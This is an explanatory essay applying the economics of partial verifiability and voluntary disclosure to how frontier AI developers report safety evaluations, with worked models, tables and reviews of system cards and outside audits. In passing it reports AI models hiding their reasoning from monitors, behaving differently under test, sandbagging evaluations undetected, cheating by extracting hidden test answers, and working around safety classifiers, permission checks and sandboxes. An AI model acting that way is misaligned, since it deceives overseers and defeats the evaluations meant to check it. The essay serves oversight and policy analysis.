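# Partial verifiability of AI safety evaluations and developers' incentives to take risk

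## Developers, outsiders and evidence that can be checked

Partial verifiability means that someone can prove some true findings to others but not the rest. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in this position. They test their own systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour and decide what to publish, and readers can check only part of what they publish. When a company publishes nothing about some danger, outsiders often cannot tell whether it found nothing or found something bad. Economists have studied positions like this since the early 1980s, mostly asking what people reveal. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018) asked whether control over what to reveal also changes what people choose to do in the first place. They wrote about managers, politicians and entrepreneurs, so using their work to study AI companies means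 applying it to a case they did not discuss.

### Who tests and who has to judge

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts an AI system as "frontier" if its general performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A frontier developer is then a company that trains such systems from scratch or significantly extends what they can do. *California SB 53* (2025) uses computing power instead, defining a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. The developer builds the system, tests it and decides what to publish. Outsiders are the customers, investors, regulators and citizens who must judge the system's safety from what the developer publishes.

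A safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or tends to do, to help people judge how dangerous it is. In a simple one, testers send the system requests for harmful instructions or abusive content and record whether it refuses. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* also describes red-teaming, in which researchers try to get past the safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questioning. Other evaluations measure specific abilities. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic tested the model's abilities in chemical and biological weapons and in automated AI research. It also assessed the risk of serious misalignment, roughly the risk that the system acts against its developer's intentions. It reported the results in the model's *System Card* (2026). A system card, or model card, is the document a developer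 publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards.

The developer usually knows far more than the card contains. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Outsiders lack this information, so policymakers sometimes have to decide without evidence that would help them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven things that developers have and that people who need evidence from them lack: the model itself, its data, internal documentation, logs of how people use the system, expertise, computing power and software infrastructure. An outsider who obtained the model and the data might still be unable to run the tests without the expertise, computing power and infrastructure.

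Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors partly because developers are limited in their own ability to anticipate the risks of what they build. But what developers do know often reaches the public indirectly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who see a widening gap between AI's power and human control. According to IBTimes UK's account of her story, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given human monitors misleading explanations. Readers could not check these warnings or the companies' replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

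### Cheap talk and hard evidence

Cheap talk is a claim that takes no effort to make and that the outsider cannot check. Hard evidence is evidence that its holder can withhold but cannot forge. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 contains something close to each. In November 2025 Anthropic replaced a chart of the model's scores on the public questions of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, with scores that the ARC Foundation had reported on a semi-private set of questions. Anthropic could have left those scores out of its card, but if it had inflated them, the Foundation might have contradicted it. The correction also revised a statement that Anthropic had trained the model only on the benchmark's public training questions, when it had trained on a reshuffled mix of the public training and test questions. Readers had little means of catching that error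 because the details of the training were internal to the company.

ARC-AGI-1 measures ability, though, and claims about danger tend to be harder to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk" and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. These claims may well be right, but an outsider can hardly confirm them.

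Such claims are not pure cheap talk, because lying can be punished. California forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a phrase as vague as "very low" leaves room for many such statements. It can also be enforced only if someone discovers that the statement was false.

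Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, formalizes these ideas by writing M(*s*) for the set of messages that a sender with finding *s* can send. Under cheap talk, M(*s*) is the same for every finding. Under full verifiability, every finding has a message that only a sender with that finding can send. Under partial verifiability, the sets can nest, meaning that a sender with one finding can send every message available to a sender with some other finding.

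In the simplest case, a developer with no result on some danger can only show nothing, while one with proof of a bad result can show the proof or show nothing. The developer with the bad result can therefore stay silent and pass for the one with no result, which cannot prove that it isn't hiding anything.

### How verifiability can be partial

Sometimes the evidence does not exist. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises Dye's 1985 model of this case, in which a sender who has evidence can pretend to have none. Outsiders' uncertainty about whether the sender has evidence matters because of an older result by Grossman and by Milgrom, known as the unraveling argument. If everyone knows that the sender holds proof, outsiders read silence as the worst news, so the sender discloses everything. With AI systems, evidence may be missing because the developer never ran the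 test or because nobody else could run it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, would not get access to the two companies' new models.

Evidence about a developer's internal safeguards is even scarcer. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, found that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an API, a remote connection for sending requests and receiving outputs. They report that the first outside assessment from within a developer's systems took place in March 2026, when one employee of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. A six-day investigation at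 OpenAI followed that summer. Outsiders have no comparable evidence about most other developers, or about these two at most other times.

Evidence can also cover some risks and not others. In one version of Ben-Porath and colleagues' model, a project succeeds or fails on two separate issues, and the agent may be able to prove the result on only one. A developer is in much the same position if it can show an outside body's score for reasoning but has nothing comparable on biological weapons. Evidence about biological weapons may be unsafe to share. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that full transcripts of a developer's internal tests would help outside evaluators verify the reported results and spot misleading ones, but detailed transcripts might also reveal hazardous information. California lets a developer redact its published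 safety documents to protect public safety or trade secrets, provided that it describes and justifies the redactions as far as those concerns permit. Outsiders may therefore get the least proof about some of the gravest dangers, partly for good reasons.

Even evidence about the right risk can be a poor guide. Some AI models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Business Standard reported that Anthropic itself warned in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A good score is then a noisy measure of safety, even when it is reported honestly.

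The value of a result also depends on choices that outsiders do not see. If a developer runs twenty versions of a test and publishes only the mildest result, the published number is true but misleading. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail to show whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Testing inside an AI company is mostly what economists call covert, meaning that the receiver of the evidence cannot watch it being gathered. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) centres its model on the distinction between covert and overt evidence gathering.

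### The order of events

The model of Ben-Porath and colleagues runs through a fixed sequence. Here it is with the developer in the place of their "agent" and outsiders in the place of their "observer":

1. The developer picks a project, meaning a choice of what to build, train or deploy. Each project is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Outsiders do not see the choice.
2. The developer may obtain evidence. With probability *q1* it holds hard evidence of the outcome, *x*, a number that is higher when things turn out better. A challenger, some other party that gains when outsiders think worse of the project, holds such evidence with probability *q2*.
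3. Whoever has evidence shows it or withholds it.
4. Outsiders form a belief, *b*, about the outcome. If they have seen evidence, *b* equals *x*. If they have seen none, *b* equals *x̂* (read "x-hat"), the silence belief: the outcome that they expect when nobody shows them anything.
5. The true outcome appears.

The developer's payoff is α*x* + (1 − α)*b*, where *x* is the actual outcome, *b* is what outsiders believed beforehand, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the actual outcome. Suppose α = 0.25 and outsiders expect an outcome of 6 if the developer shows them no proof. If the developer has proof of a poor outcome, 2, and shows it, outsiders believe 2 and the payoff is 2. If it withholds the proof, the payoff is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5. With proof of an 8, the developer does better to show it, for a payoff of 8 rather than 6.5.

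For an AI developer, α would be low if the developer raises money and signs customers long before anyone learns how safe its system was, and higher if it faces lawsuits or loses trust when the system later causes harm. The relevant sources contain no measurements of α, which surely differs between companies.

The rest applies to varying degrees. Outsiders do see some choices. In September 2026 Anthropic openly released one model in two forms, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the different levels of safeguards. But outsiders mostly do not see how a developer trained a model, which alternatives it rejected or what it runs internally, so the assumption of a hidden choice holds for a large part of the decision.

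The startup Gray Swan is a looser match for the challenger in the economic model. It pays for its own public tests of released models and controls its conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. In one set of 25 scenarios, it measured how often models exploited gaps in a test to score well without doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This evidence comes from someone other than the developer, but Gray Swan published flattering results along with damaging ones, whereas the challenger wants only to lower the outsiders' belief. A rival company or an opponent in court would fit the role better.

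The assumption that fits safety evaluations least well is that evidence proves the outcome exactly. A safety evaluation takes place before most of the benefit or harm has happened, so at best it gives a noisy forecast. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that if outsiders are certain a project always yields 2, a noisy signal of 3 will not change their minds, because they will attribute it to noise. They also find that a small amount of noise changes little if all projects have the same set of possible outcomes, but it is doubtful that the noise in current safety tests is small. The basic model also assumes that the chance of having evidence does not depend on the outcome, which would be false if more dangerous systems were better at behaving well under test.

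### Two meanings of risk

In ordinary speech and in law, risk means the prospect of harm. California law, for example, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

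In the economic models, risk means how spread out the possible outcomes are. Ben-Porath and colleagues call project F riskier than project G if the two have the same average outcome and, for every threshold *z*, the area under F's cumulative distribution up to *z* is at least as large as the area under G's. That area equals the average amount by which the outcome falls short of *z*. Suppose G yields 4 for certain and F yields 2 or 6 with equal chances, so both average 4. Against a threshold of 4, G never falls short, while F falls short by 2 half the time, or by 1 on average. F's average shortfall is at least as large as G's at every other threshold too, so F is riskier.

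Risk can mean spread or danger, and a system can have one without the other. A developer that bets on an untried product that will either flop or sell very well has chosen a wide spread, but nobody is in danger if a flop only loses money. A system that reliably helps fraudsters is dangerous but has hardly any spread, because its *x* is reliably low. The two meanings coincide when the low outcomes are harms to people, as when a developer releases a powerful system with weak safeguards that will probably hold but might fail badly. Even then the match is imperfect, because the models measure benefit and harm on one scale that developer and outsiders share, whereas a company may count a disaster as lost sales and the victims may count it differently.

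Ben-Porath and colleagues compare every choice with the first-best project, the feasible project with the highest average outcome. If outsiders learned the outcome through a process the developer could not influence, the developer would pick that project, except in the degenerate case where nothing it does affects its payoff. But in their model, when a developer with no challenger knows at step 1 that it can stay silent at step 3, it leans towards riskier projects and will accept a lower average outcome to get them.

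## What frontier laboratories report and what outsiders can check

As of late 2026, the leading AI developers publish system cards, safety frameworks and risk reports as their three main kinds of safety document. A safety framework sets out in advance which abilities the developer considers especially dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. A risk report gives the developer's argument about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic publishes all three. Its framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

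### What the documents contain

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers topics from biological weapons to the model's own welfare. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. It also had outside evaluators test versions of the model with and without the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic says their findings contributed to its decision to launch.

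The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out an argument in eight numbered claims. The third is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without Anthropic's knowledge is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four weaker claims, in two of which it calls such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Four weaker claims can together provide strong support if they are independent, but much less if a single mistake could undermine them all. A reader can see how the argument is built from the outline, but would need Anthropic's internal evidence to judge whether the claims hold. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

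OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra opens with a short safety overview and includes a dated list of changes to the card. The blogger thezvi, who regularly reads these documents, thinks OpenAI has tended to publish less than Anthropic. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called OpenAI's card for that earlier model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's.

### Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and its system card on September 22, 2026. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1), but as below CB-2, the level for novel ones. In Anthropic's evaluations, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to place Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic names no outside tester for this finding in the card's summary.

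The finding depends on where Anthropic sets the threshold as well as on how the model scored. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic had earlier changed its description of the danger from novel weapons. The old description covered models that could significantly help people who wanted to make them, while the new one covers models that could stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. That is harder to do, so fewer models will reach the threshold. Anthropic called the change a clarification in the Opus 4.8 card but a revision in the policy itself. It made the change because it considers rare expertise the limiting factor in developing novel weapons, which thezvi does not accept. Two people could therefore agree on every score in the Opus 5.5 card and still disagree about whether the model is below the threshold.

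Anthropic's finding on automated AI research has more outside support. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 is far from substituting for its researchers and engineers, and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI. METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had API access to the model for 10 business days and gave it five tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition in AI research and development and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

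Anthropic describes the external findings as consistent with its own, but METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's work is evidence about the general conclusion, while the "no sustained doubling" claim still depends on Anthropic's measurements.

Those measurements are getting harder to make. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, meaning models score too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart, and that the company was relying on impressions instead. That complaint concerned an earlier card, but the difficulty is not limited to Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) and warned that abilities relevant to AI R&D were becoming harder to measure.

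The card repeats the August risk report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. METR did not assess this conclusion. Three weeks earlier, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic does sometimes publish information that reflects badly on its earlier judgement, but outsiders are not much better able to challenge the new estimate than the old one.

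Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cybersecurity evaluation that Anthropic reports in the card. A reader cannot tell from this whether Anthropic ran others and left them out. Anthropic also says it saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities and found no evidence of a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) of critical severity. How reassuring these two findings are depends on how hard people looked for such capabilities and jailbreaks.

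Several of the remaining findings are unflattering. Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly when the requests were about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent that could write code and operate a computer, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so customers may see fewer failures.

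Other results look better for the company. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to get round the limits of its test environment about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that every attempt was of low severity and self-reported. Readers can't tell from the percentage how common the attempts were to begin with, and Anthropic rated their severity itself. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), highlights the model's score on an automated behavioural audit, the best of any model so far. Anthropic designed and ran the audit, which puts models through thousands of simulated scenarios.

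### OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Most outsiders could not confirm this by testing Astra, because OpenAI limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. They still have some reason to believe it. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing once it decided that the model might reach the Critical level. A company is less likely to invent a finding that delays its own release. This argument has limits, though,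 because a dangerous ability is also impressive, and OpenAI was presenting Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI also reported that Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection when researchers told it to evade monitoring. This result complicates OpenAI's more reassuring ones, though the company stressed that it came largely from tests that pushed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also said that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions.

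### What it would take to check a claim

The claims in these documents fall into three groups according to what a sceptic would need in order to check them. The grouping is approximate, since a claim can change groups when a developer gives more access or changes its safeguards.

| Group | Example | What a check would take |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with access to the model | Opus 5.5 handles single harmful requests slightly worse than Opus 5 | Both models and a comparable set of requests |
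| Anyone with access to the model | Opus 5.5 is better than Opus 5 at coding | Both models and a coding test |
| Only people with inside access | Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 | A version without biological safeguards, and expert testers |
| Only people with inside access | AI has not doubled the pace of development at Anthropic | Records of the company's research |
| Nobody at present | The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low | A way to rule out dangerous behaviour that tests fail to bring out |

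Outsiders with only ordinary customer access test a model together with its safeguards, which can change what is being tested. Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security, so someone who sends Opus 5.5 a series of hacking problems may be measuring Opus 4.8 much of the time. The results may be good enough to judge the product the public uses, but not what Opus 5.5 could do if someone got past the safeguards or used it inside the company without them.

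For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received access and information that ordinary customers don't get. It received the final model, a "railfree" version of it and the model's raw chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces on the way to an answer. OpenAI also updated its answers to key questions from an earlier METR questionnaire on risk.

Even so, METR could not produce a clear number when it tried to estimate the length of software task that Sol could complete. Sol often cheated, at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, it packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts. Inside access gave METR much better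 evidence than the public had, but METR still had to interpret it.

Some of developers' claims concern events that only the developer has recorded. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that its monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely launching other agents with the checks turned off. Anthropic says it found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An outsider would need the logs to verify that figure, as well as a way to find what the monitoring missed.

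The last group is the most troublesome because more access would not settle these claims. Even Anthropic cannot show that a model has no dangerous tendencies that its tests missed, and it acknowledges that current evaluations cannot identify every failure before release. A claim's wording can decide which group it belongs in. A reviewer with inside access could examine the search behind "We found no critical jailbreak," but nobody can currently check the much stronger claim "No critical jailbreak exists." Readers can easily mistake the first claim for the second.

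### Who decides what outside testers see

Outside tests should help check claims that need inside access, but the developer has considerable control over the tests. It supplies the model version, sets how long access lasts and decides which internal records to share. It may also have some control over what is published. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 test before METR approved the final text, and METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

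METR disclosed these conditions at the top of its summaries, so readers can discount the findings. They can't tell by how much, because they don't see what the developer changed or would have refused to approve. METR's account of Sol's cheating shows that unflattering results can still be published. Anthropic also reported one in the Mythos 5.1 card. An outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

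Reviewing a developer's argument about its model's risks can reveal more than testing the model. In early 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. It removed some text from the public version, either because the text would directly increase the risk of misuse or because it was commercially sensitive and had too little public benefit to justify publishing it. Anthropic's technical employees could read the full report, and the company planned to share it with some external reviewers.

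METR (2026) received an unredacted version and, on March 3, a revised one. It published reviews of both later that month and said it expected the public version to change to match the revision. It promised to update its review if any differences in the published text materially affected its opinions. The public still could not read the redacted passages, but could read the opinion of a reviewer who had. The value of that opinion depends on the reviewer's judgement and independence, but this arrangement is clearly better than one in which nobody outside the company sees the redacted text.

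### Grades for transparency and safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has tried to compare developers systematically. The Summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using the American scale, on which an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the areas.

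| Company | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- |

The grades for risk assessment cover a company's own tests for dangerous capabilities, the effort it put into drawing those capabilities out, and whether independent experts tested the model or reviewed the company's evaluations. Information sharing includes reporting serious incidents to governments and publishing the instructions that guide a model's behaviour, but also a company's position on safety legislation and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. Anthropic's B+ in this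 area therefore does not mean that readers could verify most of what it reported.

The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, so small differences between companies may mean little. The gap between the top three and the rest is large enough to take more seriously, but the institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to distinguish a company that does little about safety from one that publishes little. DeepSeek's F for risk assessment could reflect weak testing, unpublished testing or both. The institute also could not independently verify what companies said about themselves and had to assume that official reports were truthful, so a company could in principle improve its grade with a false report as well as with better practice.

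### Missing, late and corrected reports

Some developers have not published information that outsiders would want to read. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither Z.ai nor Alibaba Cloud had published a safety framework by the summer of 2026, and the institute also urged DeepSeek and Mistral to publish full ones. It found no data from xAI on its models' ability to carry out AI research, and no procedure at xAI linking dangerous results to release decisions. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and this was the first time xAI had not responded since the index began.

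These gaps have different causes and probably deserve different reactions. The institute gave its graders information about Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by what American and European companies usually publish. The graders still objected that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek deferred entirely to government guidance on the most extreme risks.

Other information arrives after the decisions it might have influenced. Anthropic planned to publish its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 shortly after launching the model, so early customers had to decide without it whether to use the model. METR's public review followed in March. Publishing late is less serious than never publishing, but anyone who relied on the model in the meantime had less evidence than Anthropic did.

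Published results can also change. On September 22, 2026, 19 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI (2026) revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The same day, it said it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. OpenAI deserves credit for keeping a dated list of changes, which makes these revisions easy to find. But ordinary readers would have struggled to find the configuration error themselves, and a developer that never corrected its published results would look more reliable than one that did.

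### When a bad result carries a price

Safety frameworks are meant to tie a developer's decisions to the results of its evaluations. If a test shows that a model has crossed some threshold, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or stop development. This requirement also gives the developer more reason not to admit a bad result.

The basic model of Ben-Porath and colleagues has no such cost, but it is easy to add one. Call it *c*, and suppose that the developer pays it if it publishes a bad result. Showing proof of an outcome *x* then yields *x* − *c*, while silence still yields α*x* + (1 − α)*x̂*, with α the weight on the actual outcome and *x̂* the silence belief. The advantage of silence over disclosure is therefore

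(1 − α)(*x̂* − *x*) + *c*.

In the earlier example, α was 0.25, outsiders expected a result of 6, and the developer could prove a result of 2. Its payoff was 3 higher if it stayed silent than if it disclosed. If disclosure also triggers a response that lowers its payoff by 1.5, the difference grows to 4.5. Such a response can also lead the developer to withhold a result it would otherwise disclose. If it can prove a result of 7, disclosing raises its payoff by 0.75 without the response but lowers it by 0.75 with the response. Something like this could happen with AI because the same ability can please investors and cross a danger threshold.

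This calculation assumes that the developer avoids the cost *c* by staying silent. Frameworks usually tie the response to what the developer finds, whether or not it publishes the finding. A developer that always kept its promises would therefore incur *c* even if it stayed silent, although it might then prefer not to run the test. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer kept a promise about a result they have never seen, so a less scrupulous developer could break the promise and avoid *c*.

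Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the company's earlier promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also made published risk reports a central part of the policy.

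In the formula, the change makes *c* smaller, so Anthropic has less to gain from hiding or softening a dangerous result. That is an advantage of the change, though there is no evidence here that it was Anthropic's reason for making it. But the company also has less to lose by building the dangerous model in the first place. The new condition also depends on Anthropic's view of its lead over competitors, which outsiders cannot easily check because they do not know what each company has yet to release.

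OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some of its graders described this as a "moving goalpost", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse its change. A better-designed promise might require the same sacrifice from a company but be harder to avoid, for instance if someone outside the company decided whether a model had reached the threshold for a pause.

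Developers cannot remove every drawback of disclosure by rewriting their own policies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. This may make developers hesitate to describe their next models' abilities in detail. OpenAI nevertheless announced that Astra had reached its Critical level, after a delay and with restrictions on access. It may have judged that silence would gain it little because users would soon discover how capable the model was.

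## What outsiders can infer from silence

How much a developer gains by withholding a bad result depends on what outsiders conclude when they see no result. The classic answer in economics is that the developer gains nothing. The argument goes back to two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good news and bad news*. In one of Milgrom's examples, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable.

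### The unraveling argument

In a simple example, a safety test has five equally likely scores: 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Everyone knows that the developer has a score and can prove it. If developers stayed silent whatever their score, outsiders would expect the average, 60, so a developer with 80 or 100 would benefit from showing its score. The scores left would be 20, 40 and 60, which average 40, so a developer with 60 would show its score too. That would leave 20 and 40, which average 30, so a developer with 40 would also show its score. Outsiders who see no score can therefore correctly infer that it is 20.

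The developer in this story is not honest, and no law forces it to publish. It discloses because outsiders would otherwise think worse of it than it deserves. But the argument depends on several assumptions:

- Everyone knows that the developer has the evidence.
- The evidence proves the result, and showing it costs next to nothing.
- Outsiders know which results the developer would like them to believe in.
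- Outsiders assume the worst about whatever the developer withholds.

In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth (2019) call the scepticism that the last assumption requires "extreme". The third assumption often goes unstated because a salesman obviously wants buyers to think well of his product. An AI developer's preference is less obvious, since a missing hacking score could be embarrassingly low or alarmingly high. The calculations below avoid this ambiguity by using a safety outcome that every audience prefers to be higher.

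### When the evidence may not exist

Escudé credits Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) with starting the literature on senders who may have nothing to disclose. Ben-Porath and colleagues' model builds on that work. Suppose there is no challenger and the safety outcome, *x*, is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The developer can prove the outcome with probability *q1*. When it can, it shows *x* if *x* is at least the silence belief, *x̂*, and otherwise stays silent.

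The weight on the true outcome, α, does not affect this rule as long as it is below 1. When the developer decides what to publish, it can no longer change the outcome, so α*x* is the same whether it discloses or not. Even a developer that cares a great deal about the outcome therefore has a reason to hide a bad result.

To find *x̂*, outsiders have to consider everyone who might be silent. With probability 1 − *q1* the developer has no evidence, and its outcome is then 50 on average. With probability *q1* × *x̂*/100 it has evidence of an outcome below *x̂* and hides it. Those hidden outcomes average *x̂*/2. Since *x̂* is the average across all silent developers, the amount by which developers without evidence exceed it must balance the amount by which developers with hidden results fall short:

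(1 − *q1*)(50 − *x̂*) = *q1* × (*x̂*/100) × (*x̂*/2)

Multiplying both sides by 200 and then adding (1 − *q1*)*x̂*² to each gives

(1 − *q1*)(100 − *x̂*)² = *x̂*²

and taking square roots and rearranging gives

*x̂* = 100 × √(1 − *q1*) / (1 + √(1 − *q1*)).

By the same reasoning, the chance that the developer is silent is √(1 − *q1*), and the share of silent developers that are hiding something is 1 − √(1 − *q1*).

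| Evidence probability (*q1*) | Silence belief (*x̂*) | Chance of silence | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 10% | 90% |

Silence stays ambiguous even when developers are very likely to have evidence. At *q1* = 0.9, only one developer in ten lacks evidence, but developers with good results publish them, so those without evidence make up almost a third of the silent group. Their outcomes average 50, while the hidden outcomes average 12. Outsiders therefore expect an outcome of 24 from a silent developer, which is correct on average but wrong for nearly every individual developer. A developer hiding a 10 looks 14 points better than it should, partly because outsiders can't distinguish it from developers without evidence, which look worse on average as a result.

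The ambiguity also fades slowly. Outsiders would have to think that the developer had evidence about 99.99% of the time before *x̂* fell to 1. As Ben-Porath and colleagues point out, the unraveling argument applies in full when *q1* equals 1, because the developer can no longer pretend to have no evidence.

Nobody has measured *q1* for AI developers, and the even spread from 0 to 100 is a convenient assumption. Still, the formula suggests that outsiders should read silence differently for different tests. If a developer published results from the same test for each of its last several models, it very probably ran the test on the new one, and a missing result should worry people. If hardly anyone runs the test, a missing result means little. At *q1* = 0.1, the silence belief is 49, almost what it would be if outsiders had not noticed anything missing.

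### When showing evidence costs something

A developer may also stay silent when everyone knows that the evidence exists, if disclosing it is costly. Escudé cites Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) for models of this kind. In these models the cost, *c*, applies to publishing any result, whereas a safety framework can make it costly to publish a *bad* one. The cost might represent the work of preparing a report or the loss of a commercial secret.

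Suppose a developer cares only about what outsiders believe (α = 0) and hides every outcome below some threshold *t*. Outsiders who see nothing expect *t*/2. At the threshold, showing the result raises their belief from *t*/2 to *t*, and the developer is indifferent when this gain equals the cost of showing it, *c*, so the threshold is 2*c*. With a cost of 5 points on the 100-point scale, the developer hides everything below 10. With a cost of 20, it hides everything below 40, including many results that are mediocre rather than terrible.

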